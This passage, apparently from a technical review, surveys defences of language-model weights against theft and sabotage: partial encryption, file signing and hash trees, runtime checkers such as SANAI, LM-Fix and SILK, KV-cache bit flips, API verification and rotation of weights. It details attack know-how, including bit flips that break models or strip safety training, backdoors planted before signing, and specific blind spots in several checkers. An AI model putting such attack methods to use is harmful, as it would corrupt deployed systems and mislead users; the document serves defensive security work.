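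Designers have responded to such attacks with stronger disguises. ArrowMatch, an attack from 2025, defeated shuffling and rescaling, so its developers proposed ArrowCloak, which adds a low-rank mask to both. ArrowCloak is one of the seven schemes in the new study. Zhou and colleagues propose two more operations, one that mixes columns and one that also transforms rows. With these in place, Collapse produced copies that were on average no better than those an attacker could make by querying the model. But they tested only the existing attack, not one redesigned for the new disguise, and they do not claim that the new disguise is secure in general.

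### Protecting everything instead

Partial hiding is worth this risk only if it saves enough time, and the saving depends on how often the computer must decrypt the weights. The saving is small for a file in storage or on its way to a server, because the computer decrypts it only once each time the model loads. At 10 gigabytes a second, decrypting a 2-terabyte file takes 200 seconds, so encrypting only the critical weights would save about three minutes per start. Encrypting the whole file also leaves a thief with no readable weights to repair.

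Encryption stops protecting the weights once they are decrypted into ordinary memory. Ahn and colleagues also consider full encryption too inefficient for phones and similar devices, because the device has to load the whole decrypted model into memory to run it. If a device instead keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them for each use, encrypting only some of them saves a lot of time. On Min and colleagues' experimental chip, decryption took 58% of a compressed ResNet-18's running time when they encrypted everything and 2.76% when they encrypted only the selected pieces.

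For large models, the main alternative is confidential computing, in which the hardware protects the whole model while it runs. Recent Intel and AMD server processors offer secure areas with many gigabytes of memory, and NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs offer similar protection. Saini and colleagues note that such hardware is still not available everywhere. Where it is available, partial hiding is hard to justify on speed. The split system in their tests was 13 times slower than an unprotected GPU even when it reused noise, which is insecure, so it would be faster than a confidential GPU only if confidential computing slowed the GPU by more than that. LoREnc and LLA, which avoid noise, add less than 1% to the computation, at least in their lighter settings, but their resistance to a determined thief is largely untested.

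Partial hiding makes the most sense on phones and other small devices, because many of them can't run a large model securely at all. It may be enough to discourage casual copying of a model that is only slightly better than the free ones, but it is a poor choice for a model that a competitor or a government would pay to have. Once millions of devices hold the exposed part, the developer can't take it back, and anyone who kept a copy can try again when better attacks are developed.

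## Is it enough to check only the critical weights for tampering?

No, because a saboteur can also break or redirect the model by changing many of the other weights. Checking only the critical weights also saves very little time, since a defender can check every bit of a trillion-parameter model in a few minutes. The harder task is to keep checking while the model runs, because a weight can change in memory after the file has passed inspection.

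### Checking the whole file

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing any bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The check needs no list of critical weights, since it detects a flipped bit in the least important weight as reliably as one in a super weight.

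A saboteur who can replace the file might also replace a hash published next to it. Developers therefore sign the hash with a private key that only they hold, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). One signature covers a list of all the model's files, each with its hash. The list can include the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so that the check also detects changes to those files.

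The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the format puts the list and its signature in one envelope, then puts that in a bundle that tools from Sigstore, an open-source signing project, can read. Sigstore lets a signer use an identity, such as an email address, instead of managing a key. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check that the signature came from a specific IBM address. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that two large model distributors, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting it.

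Signing matters particularly because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that trains a model is often not the team that deploys it. A valid signature shows the deploying team that it has the file the training team approved, but not that the model is harmless. If a saboteur plants a backdoor before the training team signs the file, the backdoored model passes every later signature check.

For a very large file, a tree of hashes is more convenient than a single one. The defender splits the file into chunks, hashes each chunk, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. For four chunks,

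$$\text{root} = H\Big(H\big(H(c_1)\,\|\,H(c_2)\big)\;\|\;H\big(H(c_3)\,\|\,H(c_4)\big)\Big)$$

where $\|$ means joining two hashes end to end. A 2-terabyte file in chunks of one megabyte has two million chunks and a tree of 21 levels. Many processors can work on different chunks at once. If one weight has changed, the defender can find its chunk by comparing the new tree with the old one from the root downwards, which takes 21 steps. Anyone who trusts the root can also check a single chunk with only 21 other hashes, or 672 bytes.

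The signing library currently uses a simpler arrangement. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, it hashes either whole files or shards (pieces of a file) and puts all the hashes in one signed list. This also lets the hashing run in parallel and shows which shard has changed.

Hashing a 2-terabyte model at an assumed 10 gigabytes a second takes 200 seconds. That speed usually requires several processor cores, but the computer has to read the whole file to load the model anyway and can hash it at the same time. Checking only the super weights would save at most 200 seconds each time the model starts.

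### After the model has loaded

A company may keep a model in memory for days or weeks, and a hash taken at loading time can't detect a bit that Rowhammer flips afterwards.

The defender could also hash the weights in memory. The loading program often converts them to another number format or divides them among many GPUs, so the contents of memory don't match the file byte for byte, and the defender has to record new hashes immediately after a verified load. If 32 GPUs share a 2-terabyte model, each holds 62.5 gigabytes and could hash its share in about six seconds at the same assumed speed. An hourly check would take less than 0.2% of each hour, but a tampered model could give altered answers for up to an hour before the next check.

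Repeated hashing works only if the checking program reads the same memory the model uses. An attacker who has taken over the whole computer, as GPUBreach did, could switch off the check or give it an unaltered copy of the weights.

### Random samples and short lists

A defender who wants to save time might check only a random fraction $f$ of the weights. If a saboteur has changed $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

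$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Checking 1% of the weights gives the following results for the attacks described earlier, assuming that each flip hits a different weight.

| Change | Weights changed | Chance that a 1% sample finds it |
|---|---|---|
| One flip that breaks a model | 1 | 1% |
| False answers to two questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 12% |
| Largest attack on Mixtral's router | 111 | 67% |
| Any 300 changes | 300 | 95% |
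| Further training of all the weights | billions | practically 100% |

Checking a small sample of the weights can therefore reveal that someone has replaced or retrained the model, but not that someone has flipped the few bits needed to sabotage it. To have a 95% chance of finding one changed weight, the defender has to check 95% of the weights.

Repeating the check helps, especially if each round covers a different part of the model. Checking a new random 1% of the weights each round gives a 63% chance of finding a single lasting change within 100 rounds, while checking each hundredth of the model in turn is certain to find it. A saboteur who knows the order could change a weight just after it is checked, but the change would go undetected only until that weight is checked again.

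Checking a fixed list of critical weights gives much less protection for the effort. It catches accidental damage to those weights, but such damage is rare. Phi-3-mini has about 3.8 billion weights and six known super weights, so a random bit flip has about a 1 in 600 million chance of hitting one of them.

An attacker who knows which weights are checked can change others instead. SBFA still found 18 bit flips that each broke Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it was not allowed to change the model's most vulnerable matrix. Keeping the list of checked weights secret adds little protection if the defender chose them with a published method, because an attacker who has the model's weights can run the same method.

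### Checks for a running model

Several runtime methods try to detect changes sooner, or with less overhead, than repeated hashing. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an older method that computes a secret code from the most sensitive weights. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) stores error-correcting information about sensitive weights inside less sensitive ones. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's output on a fixed text with a stored result. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides a check in every block of weights, and the chip verifies the check as it reads the block.

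| Method | Language models tested | Cost while running | False alarms | After detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code over sensitive weights | none reported | not reported | not reported | no location or repair |
| SANAI | ten, up to 13 billion parameters | 0.41% more chip area for the hardware checker | none in 20 trials on one model | corrects up to 12 bits per group |
| LM-Fix | ten, up to 30 billion parameters | 1.0% to 7.7% more time | not reported | restores up to 50 weights per layer |
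| SILK | TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, up to 14 billion parameters | 0.41% more time in a simulation | not reported | discards the result |

### Codes over the sensitive weights

In the older scheme that Karamat and colleagues describe, the defender ranks the weights by sensitivity and uses a secret key to turn the top ones into a binary code. The computer keeps recalculating the code and comparing it with a stored copy, and many differing bits signal an attack. The key prevents an attacker from working out which changes would leave the code the same, but the scheme can't detect changes made only to the other weights. Tahmasivand and colleagues say that developers built such schemes for smaller networks, and doubt that they transfer directly to language models with billions of parameters.

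SANAI covers more weights and can also repair them. In the language-model tests, Rahaman and colleagues calculated 88 parity bits for each group of 12 weights, covering the top four bits of each weight (48 bits in all). A decoder can use the parity bits to correct up to 12 wrong bits in the group. A secret key determines which weights are grouped together, so an attacker who flips bits in many neighbouring weights is unlikely to cause more errors in any group than the decoder can correct. SANAI stores the parity bits in the lower bits of less sensitive layers, so they take up no additional memory.

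Each weight has only one sign bit, so flipping signs can cause at most 12 errors in a group of 12 weights. The code can therefore undo any number of sign flips in the layers it protects. An attack that flipped 1.17 million signs in Llama-3-8B-Instruct had no effect after correction. In another test, 160 flips lowered the same model's MMLU score from 70% to 37%, and SANAI restored it to 70%.

An attacker who knows the code can do more by flipping several bits of the same weight. In Qwen2-0.5B, SANAI still corrected 1,300 such errors when the attacker didn't have the key that determines the groups, but an attacker who has the key can overload groups on purpose.

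Experiments by Rahaman and colleagues show why a defender shouldn't rely on protecting only selected weights. When they chose the weights by size, they missed the small attention matrices that the attacks target, and the language model collapsed as if it had no protection. A ranking based on gradients did include those matrices. In an image classifier with 10% of its weights protected, the code corrected every group it covered after 500 flips, but accuracy was only 1.5% because other flips had landed in the unprotected 90%.

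The paper's claim that accuracy stays within about one percentage point at error rates up to 12% comes from image classifiers. When 6% of the bits in its protected layers were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B kept its perplexity of 7.72, but its MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the drop to parity that they had to store inside the protected layers. These tests also placed errors only in the protected layers. But a 6% error rate is far higher than any Rowhammer attack described above has caused, since even GPUThor flipped fewer than 1 in 10,000 bits.

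The parity bits take no extra memory, but they must reduce the precision of the weights that hold them. By the paper's formula, protecting 40% of the model puts almost five parity bits into each of the other 8-bit weights. That leaves only about three bits for the weight itself, so the good perplexities reported without errors are surprising. Another team should check these results before anyone relies on the method.

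### A checker that missed every sign flip

Rahaman and colleagues also designed two hardware checkers that examine weights in blocks of 16 as the chip reads them. Both detect errors but leave correction to software. The team tested the checkers on a small image classifier, not a language model.

Design B adds and subtracts the 16 weights in a secret pattern and checks where the total falls on a scale. Its detection rates depend strongly on which bit flips:

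| Bit flipped in an 8-bit weight | Change in the weight | Detected by Design B | Detected by Design A |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign bit | 128 steps | 0% | 100% |
| next highest bit | 64 steps | 100% | 100% |
| third highest bit | 32 steps | 50.4% | 100% |
| lowest bit | 1 step | 1.4% | 100% |

These rates fit a scale divided into strips 64 steps wide, labeled 0 and 1 in alternation. A change of 64 always moves the total into a strip with the other label, and a change of 32 does so about half the time. A sign flip is the largest change that a single flip can make to an 8-bit weight, but the checker misses it because it moves the total by 128, which is two strips, and so back to the same label.

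Rahaman and colleagues prefer Design A, which stores parity in the lowest bits of the block. They report that it detects every single-bit flip. However, its code covers only 126 of the block's 128 bits, so the lowest bits of two weights seem to be unprotected. Flipping one of those bits changes its weight by one step.

Design A has a more serious limit. It can detect any four bit flips in a block, but five carefully chosen flips can turn one valid block into another. A secret mask over the parity doesn't prevent this, because the mask is the same before and after the change. The design is therefore good at finding random faults but weak against an attacker who can choose exactly which bits to flip.

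### Comparing the output with a stored answer

LM-Fix checks the weights by running the model on a fixed text. The defender first runs the text through the clean model and stores the scores from which the model would choose its next token. Later, the running model processes the same text, and any difference from the stored scores sets off an alarm. The test also detects faults in the processor's cache or arithmetic, which hashing the memory would miss.

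Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped 500,000 random single bits in each of ten models. A longer test text uses more of the weights in more ways, so it detects more of the flips but takes more time to run.

| Length of test text | Single flips detected | Additional running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

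The abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94%, but half of the models had lower rates at 200 tokens. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Rounding probably erased their small effects when the model added them to much larger numbers. The running times are for a check after every reply of up to 200 tokens, and checking less often would take less time.

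Tahmasivand and colleagues also tested two published attacks that make a model ignore its safety training. LM-Fix detected both in every configuration they tried, from 5 to 25 bit flips. But the attackers had not designed those flips to avoid the test. Karamat and colleagues object that a fixed test text may not activate every neuron, and that an attacker who knows the text can exploit this.

Running the model on a short text can miss tampering in its input table, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A 200-token text reads at most 200 rows, so it can't reveal a change to any other row, such as the one for a rare word, unless the model also uses the table as its output layer. The test can also miss changes to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, so if the router chose them at random, a 200-token test would miss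 about 3% of the experts in a layer, and repeating it would miss the same ones.

The comparison also requires an exact match. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so a harmless change in how the server schedules its work might set off a false alarm. Tahmasivand and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

### Checking every block as the chip reads it

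SILK puts a guard between the processor and its memory. It divides 4-bit weights into units of 512 and uses the lowest bit of each weight, which matters least, to hold a hidden check. If $z$ is the list of those 512 bits, the developer flips some of them until

$$Hz = c$$

in arithmetic where $1+1=0$. $H$ is a secret table of zeros and ones, and $c$ is a 36-bit value that depends on a secret key, the other bits of the unit and all the units before it in the same segment. The guard repeats the calculation when the processor reads the weights. Because each check depends on the earlier units, it also detects someone moving valid weights to a different place.

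A blind change has about a 1 in 69 billion chance of passing one 36-bit check. An attacker who studies how the developer chose the flipped bits can raise that chance by a factor of up to about 500, so the processor normally waits for the next unit to pass as well before it starts computing. No result leaves the chip until the whole segment of 32 units has passed a check against a 128-bit tag. The guard locks the key after 64 failures, and Qi and colleagues calculate that a forger has at most about a 1 in 5 × 10³⁶ chance of passing this final check in 64 attempts.

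Altering so many low bits can damage the model. When Qi and colleagues put the checks in fixed positions, TinyLlama's perplexity rose by 29.5%. They reduced the rise to 0.07% by choosing the least harmful bits and adjusting later weights to compensate. Across the 4-bit models they tested, the average rise was below 0.4%.

Of the four methods, SILK is the best protection against a deliberate forger, because it covers all the weights and works even if the attacker knows how it works. But the tests used simulated hardware and measured successful forgeries only with checks of 4 to 8 bits. The odds of forging a full-size check come from a mathematical analysis. Operators can't add the guard to GPUs they already own, and with its buffers it takes up about a quarter of the area of the small processor in the study. SILK also can't keep the service running during an attack, because a saboteur who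 keeps flipping bits can make the guard discard every result.

### Finding and repairing a changed weight

The simplest repair is to reload the signed file, which restores every weight exactly. Reloading a 2-terabyte model takes at least a few minutes, and a small device may have to download the file again.

LM-Fix can restore individual weights without a reload. It first compares the output of each layer with a stored result to find the damaged layer, then runs similar tests on the rows and columns of its matrices to find the damaged positions. For each matrix, the defender has stored totals of the form $y=\sum_i x_i w_i$, where the $x_i$ are known test numbers. If only weight $j$ has changed, its original value is

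$$w_j = \frac{y-\sum_{i\ne j} x_i w_i}{x_j}$$

Restoring several wrong weights requires several totals. Tahmasivand and colleagues treat the stored bits of each weight as a whole number, so rounding doesn't affect the result. The totals needed to restore up to 50 weights per layer take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, and the defender has to protect them from tampering too. Repairing the weights this way was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model.

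Karamat and colleagues instead run the same text through the damaged model and a clean copy, and look for the first layer where the internal vectors diverge. They then hash only the matrices in that layer and compare individual weights in any whose hashes don't match. This found the fault in every layer they tested, with about one hundredth as many comparisons as checking every weight. Replacing the damaged matrix restored the original accuracy. A stored tree of hashes would also locate the fault, and it is much smaller than a second copy of the model.

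Their other method works without a clean copy. It multiplies the contribution of layer $\ell$ by a factor $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.4, measures how much the model's loss changes, and adds up the changes:

$$\text{score}(\ell)=\sum_{\alpha}\big|\text{loss}(\ell,\alpha)-\text{loss}(\ell,1)\big|$$

A layer that adds extremely large numbers has a much higher score than the others, so the operator can find it and switch it off. After one damaging flip, switching off the layer raised Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the attack. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69% before the attack.

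Switching off a layer of Llama-3.1-8B removes about 218 million weights to neutralise one, so this is an emergency measure. It may also fail in the first two layers, where SBFA found many of that model's critical bits and where the model may depend on a super weight. Karamat and colleagues did not damage either of these layers. The method also works only if a fault visibly changes the loss, which a well-made backdoor wouldn't do.

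### Corrupted context instead of corrupted weights

A model can give altered answers even if all its weights are correct. To save time, a server keeps a key-value cache, which stores some of the numbers the attention step calculated for earlier text. If many requests begin with the same instructions, the server calculates these numbers once and reuses them, so a bit flip in the shared copy affects every later request that begins with those instructions.

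In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) simulated such flips in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. In each of 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, they flipped one bit of a randomly chosen number. At 13 of the 16 bit positions, the model almost always still wrote sensible text, but between 20% and 50% of its replies changed. Flipping the highest exponent bit changed 92% of replies and usually produced gibberish.

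Most of the changes were small. In one reply, the model suggested "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as the name of an atom in a design. The experiments don't show that an attacker can choose what will change, so this kind of tampering is less useful for sabotage than making a model give a specific false answer. It would be hard to notice, though, because replies to requests that began with different text didn't change at all. The damage did not fade over 100 further requests.

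Neither a hash of the weights nor LM-Fix's fixed test would detect this, because the damaged numbers belong to other users' text. Yamamoto and Matsuura instead hash each cached block when the server creates it and again before each reuse. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recalculates it from the weights. The check caught all 120 flips in a test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. SILK also covers cached numbers. It hides checks in the lowest bits or in spare codes, such as a second way of writing zero.

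The hashing caused no measurable slowdown, but Yamamoto and Matsuura tested it with one request at a time on a workstation whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, each check of a Qwen3-8B block would require copying about 2.25 mebibytes from the GPU to the processor. The check would also miss a bit flip that occurs after it but before the GPU reads the block. vLLM's developers declined the proposed change because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments, and nobody has yet carried out the attack with real Rowhammer flips.

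### When the customer cannot see the weights

Customers who use a model through an API can't hash its weights to check whether the company is running a cheaper or altered version. They can instead test the answers statistically, or ask for a signed report from the hardware or a mathematical proof.

To run a statistical test, the customer needs a trusted copy of the model or a collection of its answers. They send the same prompts to the API many times and check whether its answers have the same distribution as the trusted model's. This can expose a different model or heavy quantization. Zhang, Rando and colleagues' method for identifying the number format behind an API's scores is a narrow test of this kind.

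The test is much less sensitive to a single changed weight, unless the change breaks the model. If a change raises the probability of some answer from 50% to 51%, the customer needs about 39,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A change that affects only one question remains hidden unless the customer happens to ask that question. A dishonest company could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

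If the API reports exact probabilities, the customer can compare those instead and may detect much smaller changes. But the probabilities also vary slightly between different GPUs, so the customer has to allow some tolerance, and many single-weight changes would fall within it.

Hardware attestation uses a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The chip hashes the software it starts and signs a report, which the customer can check against the manufacturer's public key. If that software also hashes the weights before loading them and includes the result in the report, the customer can detect a change to even one weight in the file. The report covers only the moment of measurement, so the customer also has to rely on the hardware to prevent or detect later changes, such as a bit flip in memory. Attestation fails if someone extracts the chip's key or finds a flaw in the software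 that does the measuring.

A cryptographic proof requires less trust in the hardware. The company first publishes a short commitment to its weights, similar to the root of a hash tree. With each reply, it sends a proof that those weights produced the reply from the customer's prompt. If the model chooses words at random, the proof has to cover the random numbers too. The customer can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights.

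If one changed weight leads to a different reply, the company has practically no chance of producing a valid proof for that reply. A change that doesn't affect the calculation, such as one in an expert the router did not choose, makes no difference to that customer. But constructing a proof takes far more computation than running the model.

A company could reduce the computation by proving only a random 1% of its replies, provided it can't tell in advance which ones the customer will select. By the same sampling formula, the customer has a 95% chance of detecting an altered weight within about 300 replies if the weight changes every reply, but a 1% chance if it changes only one important reply.

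### When the hash changes but the behaviour does not

A hash can be too strict as well as too narrow, because it depends on the file's exact bits rather than the model's behavior. Quantizing a model, rotating its residual stream or adding SILK's checks changes the file's hash, even if the model answers almost every question as before.

Quantized and backdoored models both have new hashes and pass ordinary tests, so a user cannot use either check to distinguish quantization from sabotage. Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient test of the outputs.

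The solution is to record how each file was made. Whoever quantizes a model can verify the original file's signature, publish the exact program and settings used, and sign the new file. If the conversion always gives the same result, anyone with the original weights can repeat it and compare the hashes. The comparison detects even a single changed weight, although the legitimate conversion has altered nearly all of them.

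Checking that every new weight is close to the old one is not enough. Many quantization methods sometimes round a weight to the second-nearest value to compensate for errors elsewhere, which leaves a choice between two acceptable values for many weights. SILK uses this freedom to hide 36 bits of information in every 512 weights, and a saboteur might use it to hide something else.

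## Can models be built so that no single weight matters?

A developer can rewrite a trained model so that no single number in its large matrices matters much, without changing what the model computes. The usual way is to rotate the model's internal vectors. This protects integer weights well against a few flipped bits. But the model still depends on the same internal signal, which an attacker can destroy by changing enough weights.

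### How a rotation spreads a spike

A matrix $Q$ is orthogonal if $Q^{\top}Q = I$, which means that it turns vectors without changing their length. For any such matrix,

$$Wx = (WQ^{\top})(Qx)$$

so a developer can store $WQ^{\top}$ instead of $W$, as long as the model multiplies it by $Qx$ instead of $x$.

Suppose that $x$ has 4,096 entries, one of them 1,000 and the rest zero, and that $Q$ is a scaled Hadamard matrix, which is one kind of orthogonal matrix. Every entry of $Q$ is either 1/64 or −1/64, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. Each entry of $Qx$ is then ±1,000/64, or about ±16, and the vector's length is still 1,000.

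Changing a weight by $\delta$ changes the output by $\delta$ times the input that the weight multiplies. Before the rotation, a flip in the most sensitive weight changes the output by $1{,}000\,\delta$. Afterwards, a flip anywhere in the row changes it by about $16\,\delta$. The total sensitivity stays the same, since the squares of the inputs still add up to a million. But each row now has 4,096 mildly sensitive weights instead of one very sensitive one, which is better against a saboteur who can flip only a few bits.

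The trade works only if there is a limit to how much a bit flip can change a weight. An INT8 flip moves a weight by at most 128 steps, so dividing the effect by 64 makes a real difference. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small BF16 weight multiplies it by $2^{128}$, and dividing that by 64 still leaves a factor of $2^{122}$.

### Where the rotation takes place

Rotating the residual stream adds no computation when the model runs, because the developer multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^{\top}$ in advance. Normalisation can still divide each vector by its length as before, but it also scales each channel by a learned factor, and scaling before the rotation gives a different result from scaling after it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* notes that multiplying these factors into the next matrix removes the problem.

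A super weight multiplies an enormous number that appears inside the feed-forward block. The model has to apply the rotation there as it runs, because the block works on each entry separately and a rotation made in advance would mix the entries.

A merged rotation should still make a super weight much less important. In the earlier illustration, a weight of 2 multiplies an input of 300 and adds 600 to one channel. After the developer rotates the stream, 4,096 weights of about 0.03 produce the same signal, and deleting one of them removes under 2% of its length. But each of them still multiplies 300, so a flipped bit in one remains dangerous. Rotating the down projection's 11,000 or so inputs as well would reduce the 300 to about 3.

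Besides rotation, a developer could replace the neuron that feeds a super weight with two identical copies, with the outgoing weights halved in each. Deleting the super weight in one copy would leave half its effect, and Llama-7B worked about as well as before when Yu and colleagues halved its super weight. This would require one extra neuron, but it wouldn't protect against bit flips, because both copies would still produce the enormous number.

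### Testing a rotated model

Rotated Robustness, the defence that Liu and Chen proposed in March 2026, gives each matrix its own rotation. They first run 128 passages of text through the model and record the largest value that each input channel reaches. The method then mixes the channels in pairs:

$$(a,b)\;\to\;\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\;\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

One round of mixing turns a spike $a$ next to a zero into two entries of $a/\sqrt2$. A second round gives four entries of $a/2$, and 12 rounds give 4,096 entries of $a/64$. Channels with large values go through every round, and the others may go through fewer to save time. Because the rotations differ between matrices, the model has to compute them as it runs.

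The method addresses the single fatal bits that Liu and Chen found in three models. The bit is in the attention step of layer 1 (counting from zero) in Llama-2-7B, the gate projection of layer 1 in Qwen2.5-7B, and a feed-forward matrix of layer 2 in OPT-125M. All three matrices take their input from the residual stream. At least in the Llama and Qwen models, a merged rotation could therefore have spread the dangerous inputs without adding computation at run time, but Liu and Chen don't report testing this.

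They did test random flips, at the same rate of 0.0003 per bit as before, with 1,000 trials per model.

| Model | Worst perplexity, unprotected | Worst perplexity, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 32,500 | 8.4 |

No rotated model exceeded a perplexity of 100. The evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed 34 times without protection. QuaRot, a Hadamard rotation that other researchers designed for compression, did just as well, with worst-case perplexities within 0.04 of these results.

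Liu and Chen also ran the gradient-guided search on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. The attacker could read the rotated weights and calculate their gradients. Unprotected models had passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With either kind of rotation, the five largest models stayed below that perplexity through all 100 flips the attacker was allowed. Afterwards, the rotated Qwen2.5-7B still scored 84% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, close to its score before the attack.

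The new method beat QuaRot only on the three smallest models. OPT-125M lasted 79 flips instead of 40, Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted 99 instead of 80, and SmolLM2-360M never failed, compared with failing after 43 with QuaRot. Part of this advantage comes from tuning, because Liu and Chen chose broader mixing for small models after comparing settings under the same attack. With the setting they use for larger models, SmolLM2-360M failed between 30 and 50 flips, about the same as with QuaRot.

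A model that survives 100 flips chosen by this search might still be broken by a smaller set of flips. On the unprotected models, the search missed bits that were fatal on their own.

Rotated Robustness's clearer advantage over QuaRot is speed. On an NVIDIA H200, it made four models 5% to 14% slower at reading a prompt, compared with 14% to 68% for QuaRot. Rotated Robustness also slowed token generation by 0.5% to 10% and increased storage by less than 0.6%.

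These tests allowed flips only in the INT8 weights of the large matrices. Each row also has a 32-bit floating-point scale factor, and flipping the highest exponent bit of a small scale factor multiplies the whole row by $2^{128}$. The rotation does not prevent this. It also leaves the normalisation factors and the input table unprotected, and adds a few stored numbers that an attacker could target. A rotated model can therefore still have single points of failure, though they are no longer among the billions of ordinary weights.

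### Training a model with fewer outliers

Rotation deals with outliers after they have formed. Several teams have instead changed a model's design or training so that fewer of them form. One change gives each part of the attention step a way to contribute nothing, so that it no longer needs the first token as a sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues multiply the output $Y$ of the attention step by a gate:

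$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the gate depends on the current token's vector $X$. In a model with 15 billion parameters, gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), there is no evidence for gating in larger models or on texts longer than 128,000 tokens, and companies now deploy models that exceed both limits.

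A learned attention sink has a similar purpose. It adds a trained number $b$ to the calculation that turns scores $s_j$ into shares:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The shares can now sum to less than one, so the model no longer needs a real token to absorb the rest. Qiu and colleagues list changing this denominator as one promising way to reduce sinks, but they did not test how such a model responds to altered weights.

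Changing the normalisation also works. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens each, and none of the changes in the table made perplexity worse.

| Change | Largest activation | Test with altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on the attention output (Qiu and colleagues) | 1,053 → 94, averaged over layers | none reported |
| Gate for each attention head | 3,818 → 186 | none reported |
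| Extra normalisation after each block | 3,818 → 520 | none reported |
| DynamicTanh, which limits each entry separately, instead of normalisation | 3,818 → 153 | none reported |

Ordinary training settings also affect the size of activations. Without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the largest activation in the 7-billion-parameter model rose to 12,275. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reduced sinks by normalising each head's output, and its model learned faster. But that experiment likewise measured attention and training progress, not robustness to changed weights.

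Smaller activations should make some bit flips less harmful, but some fatal bits may remain. The fatal bit in Llama-2-7B acts before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fatal bit is in layer 1, and massive activations form in layers 3 and 4. Both bits depend on large inputs that exist before the massive activations form, so a design that prevents only massive activations could leave both bits fatal.

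### Other optimisers

The evidence on optimisers is mixed. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers, then rounded weights and inputs to 4 bits. They compared models that predicted text equally well before rounding. Muon had produced the mildest outliers and Shampoo the most extreme, yet at the largest size, average accuracy after rounding was 47.8% with Muon and 63.9% with Shampoo, compared with 62.5% with AdamW, the standard choice.

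They explain that the size of outliers in one layer doesn't show how rounding errors build up across layers. Where they measured may also matter, because they compared outliers at the output of the last block, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that standard models cancel their massive activations shortly before that point.

Other results favour Muon. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy from 4-bit rounding than models fine-tuned with Adam on six of eight tests. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines Muon with two design changes. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way tolerated 4-bit storage much better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Muon. In vision models, however, *S2D* (2026) found large outliers with both AdamW and Muon, and reduced them with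 an extra form of weight decay.

All four studies tested rounding, which changes nearly every weight slightly, whereas a bit flip changes one weight a lot. A model can withstand one kind of damage but not the other. LLaDA-8B, for example, works well with 3-bit weights but fails completely when one channel is removed.

### The direction still matters

Before a rotation, a spike lies in one channel $j$. Afterwards it lies along a direction $q = Qe_j$, where $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Removing that direction from the rotated vector gives

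$$Qx - q\,(q^{\top}Qx) = Q(x - x_j e_j)$$

which is the original vector with channel $j$ set to zero, then rotated. A model that fails without the channel therefore also fails without the direction.

The mechanism that creates the spike also survives rotation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that in Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block's output in a spike channel is roughly $\lambda(s^{\top}h)^2$, where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a single direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Rotating the stream turns $s$ into $Qs$ but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged.

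Liu and Chen tested an attacker who knows the rotation and confirmed that the weakness remains. They took the three fatal flips and calculated which bit flips in the rotated weights would produce the same change.

| Model | Bits changed | Weights changed | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1,906 | 512 | 2,870 |
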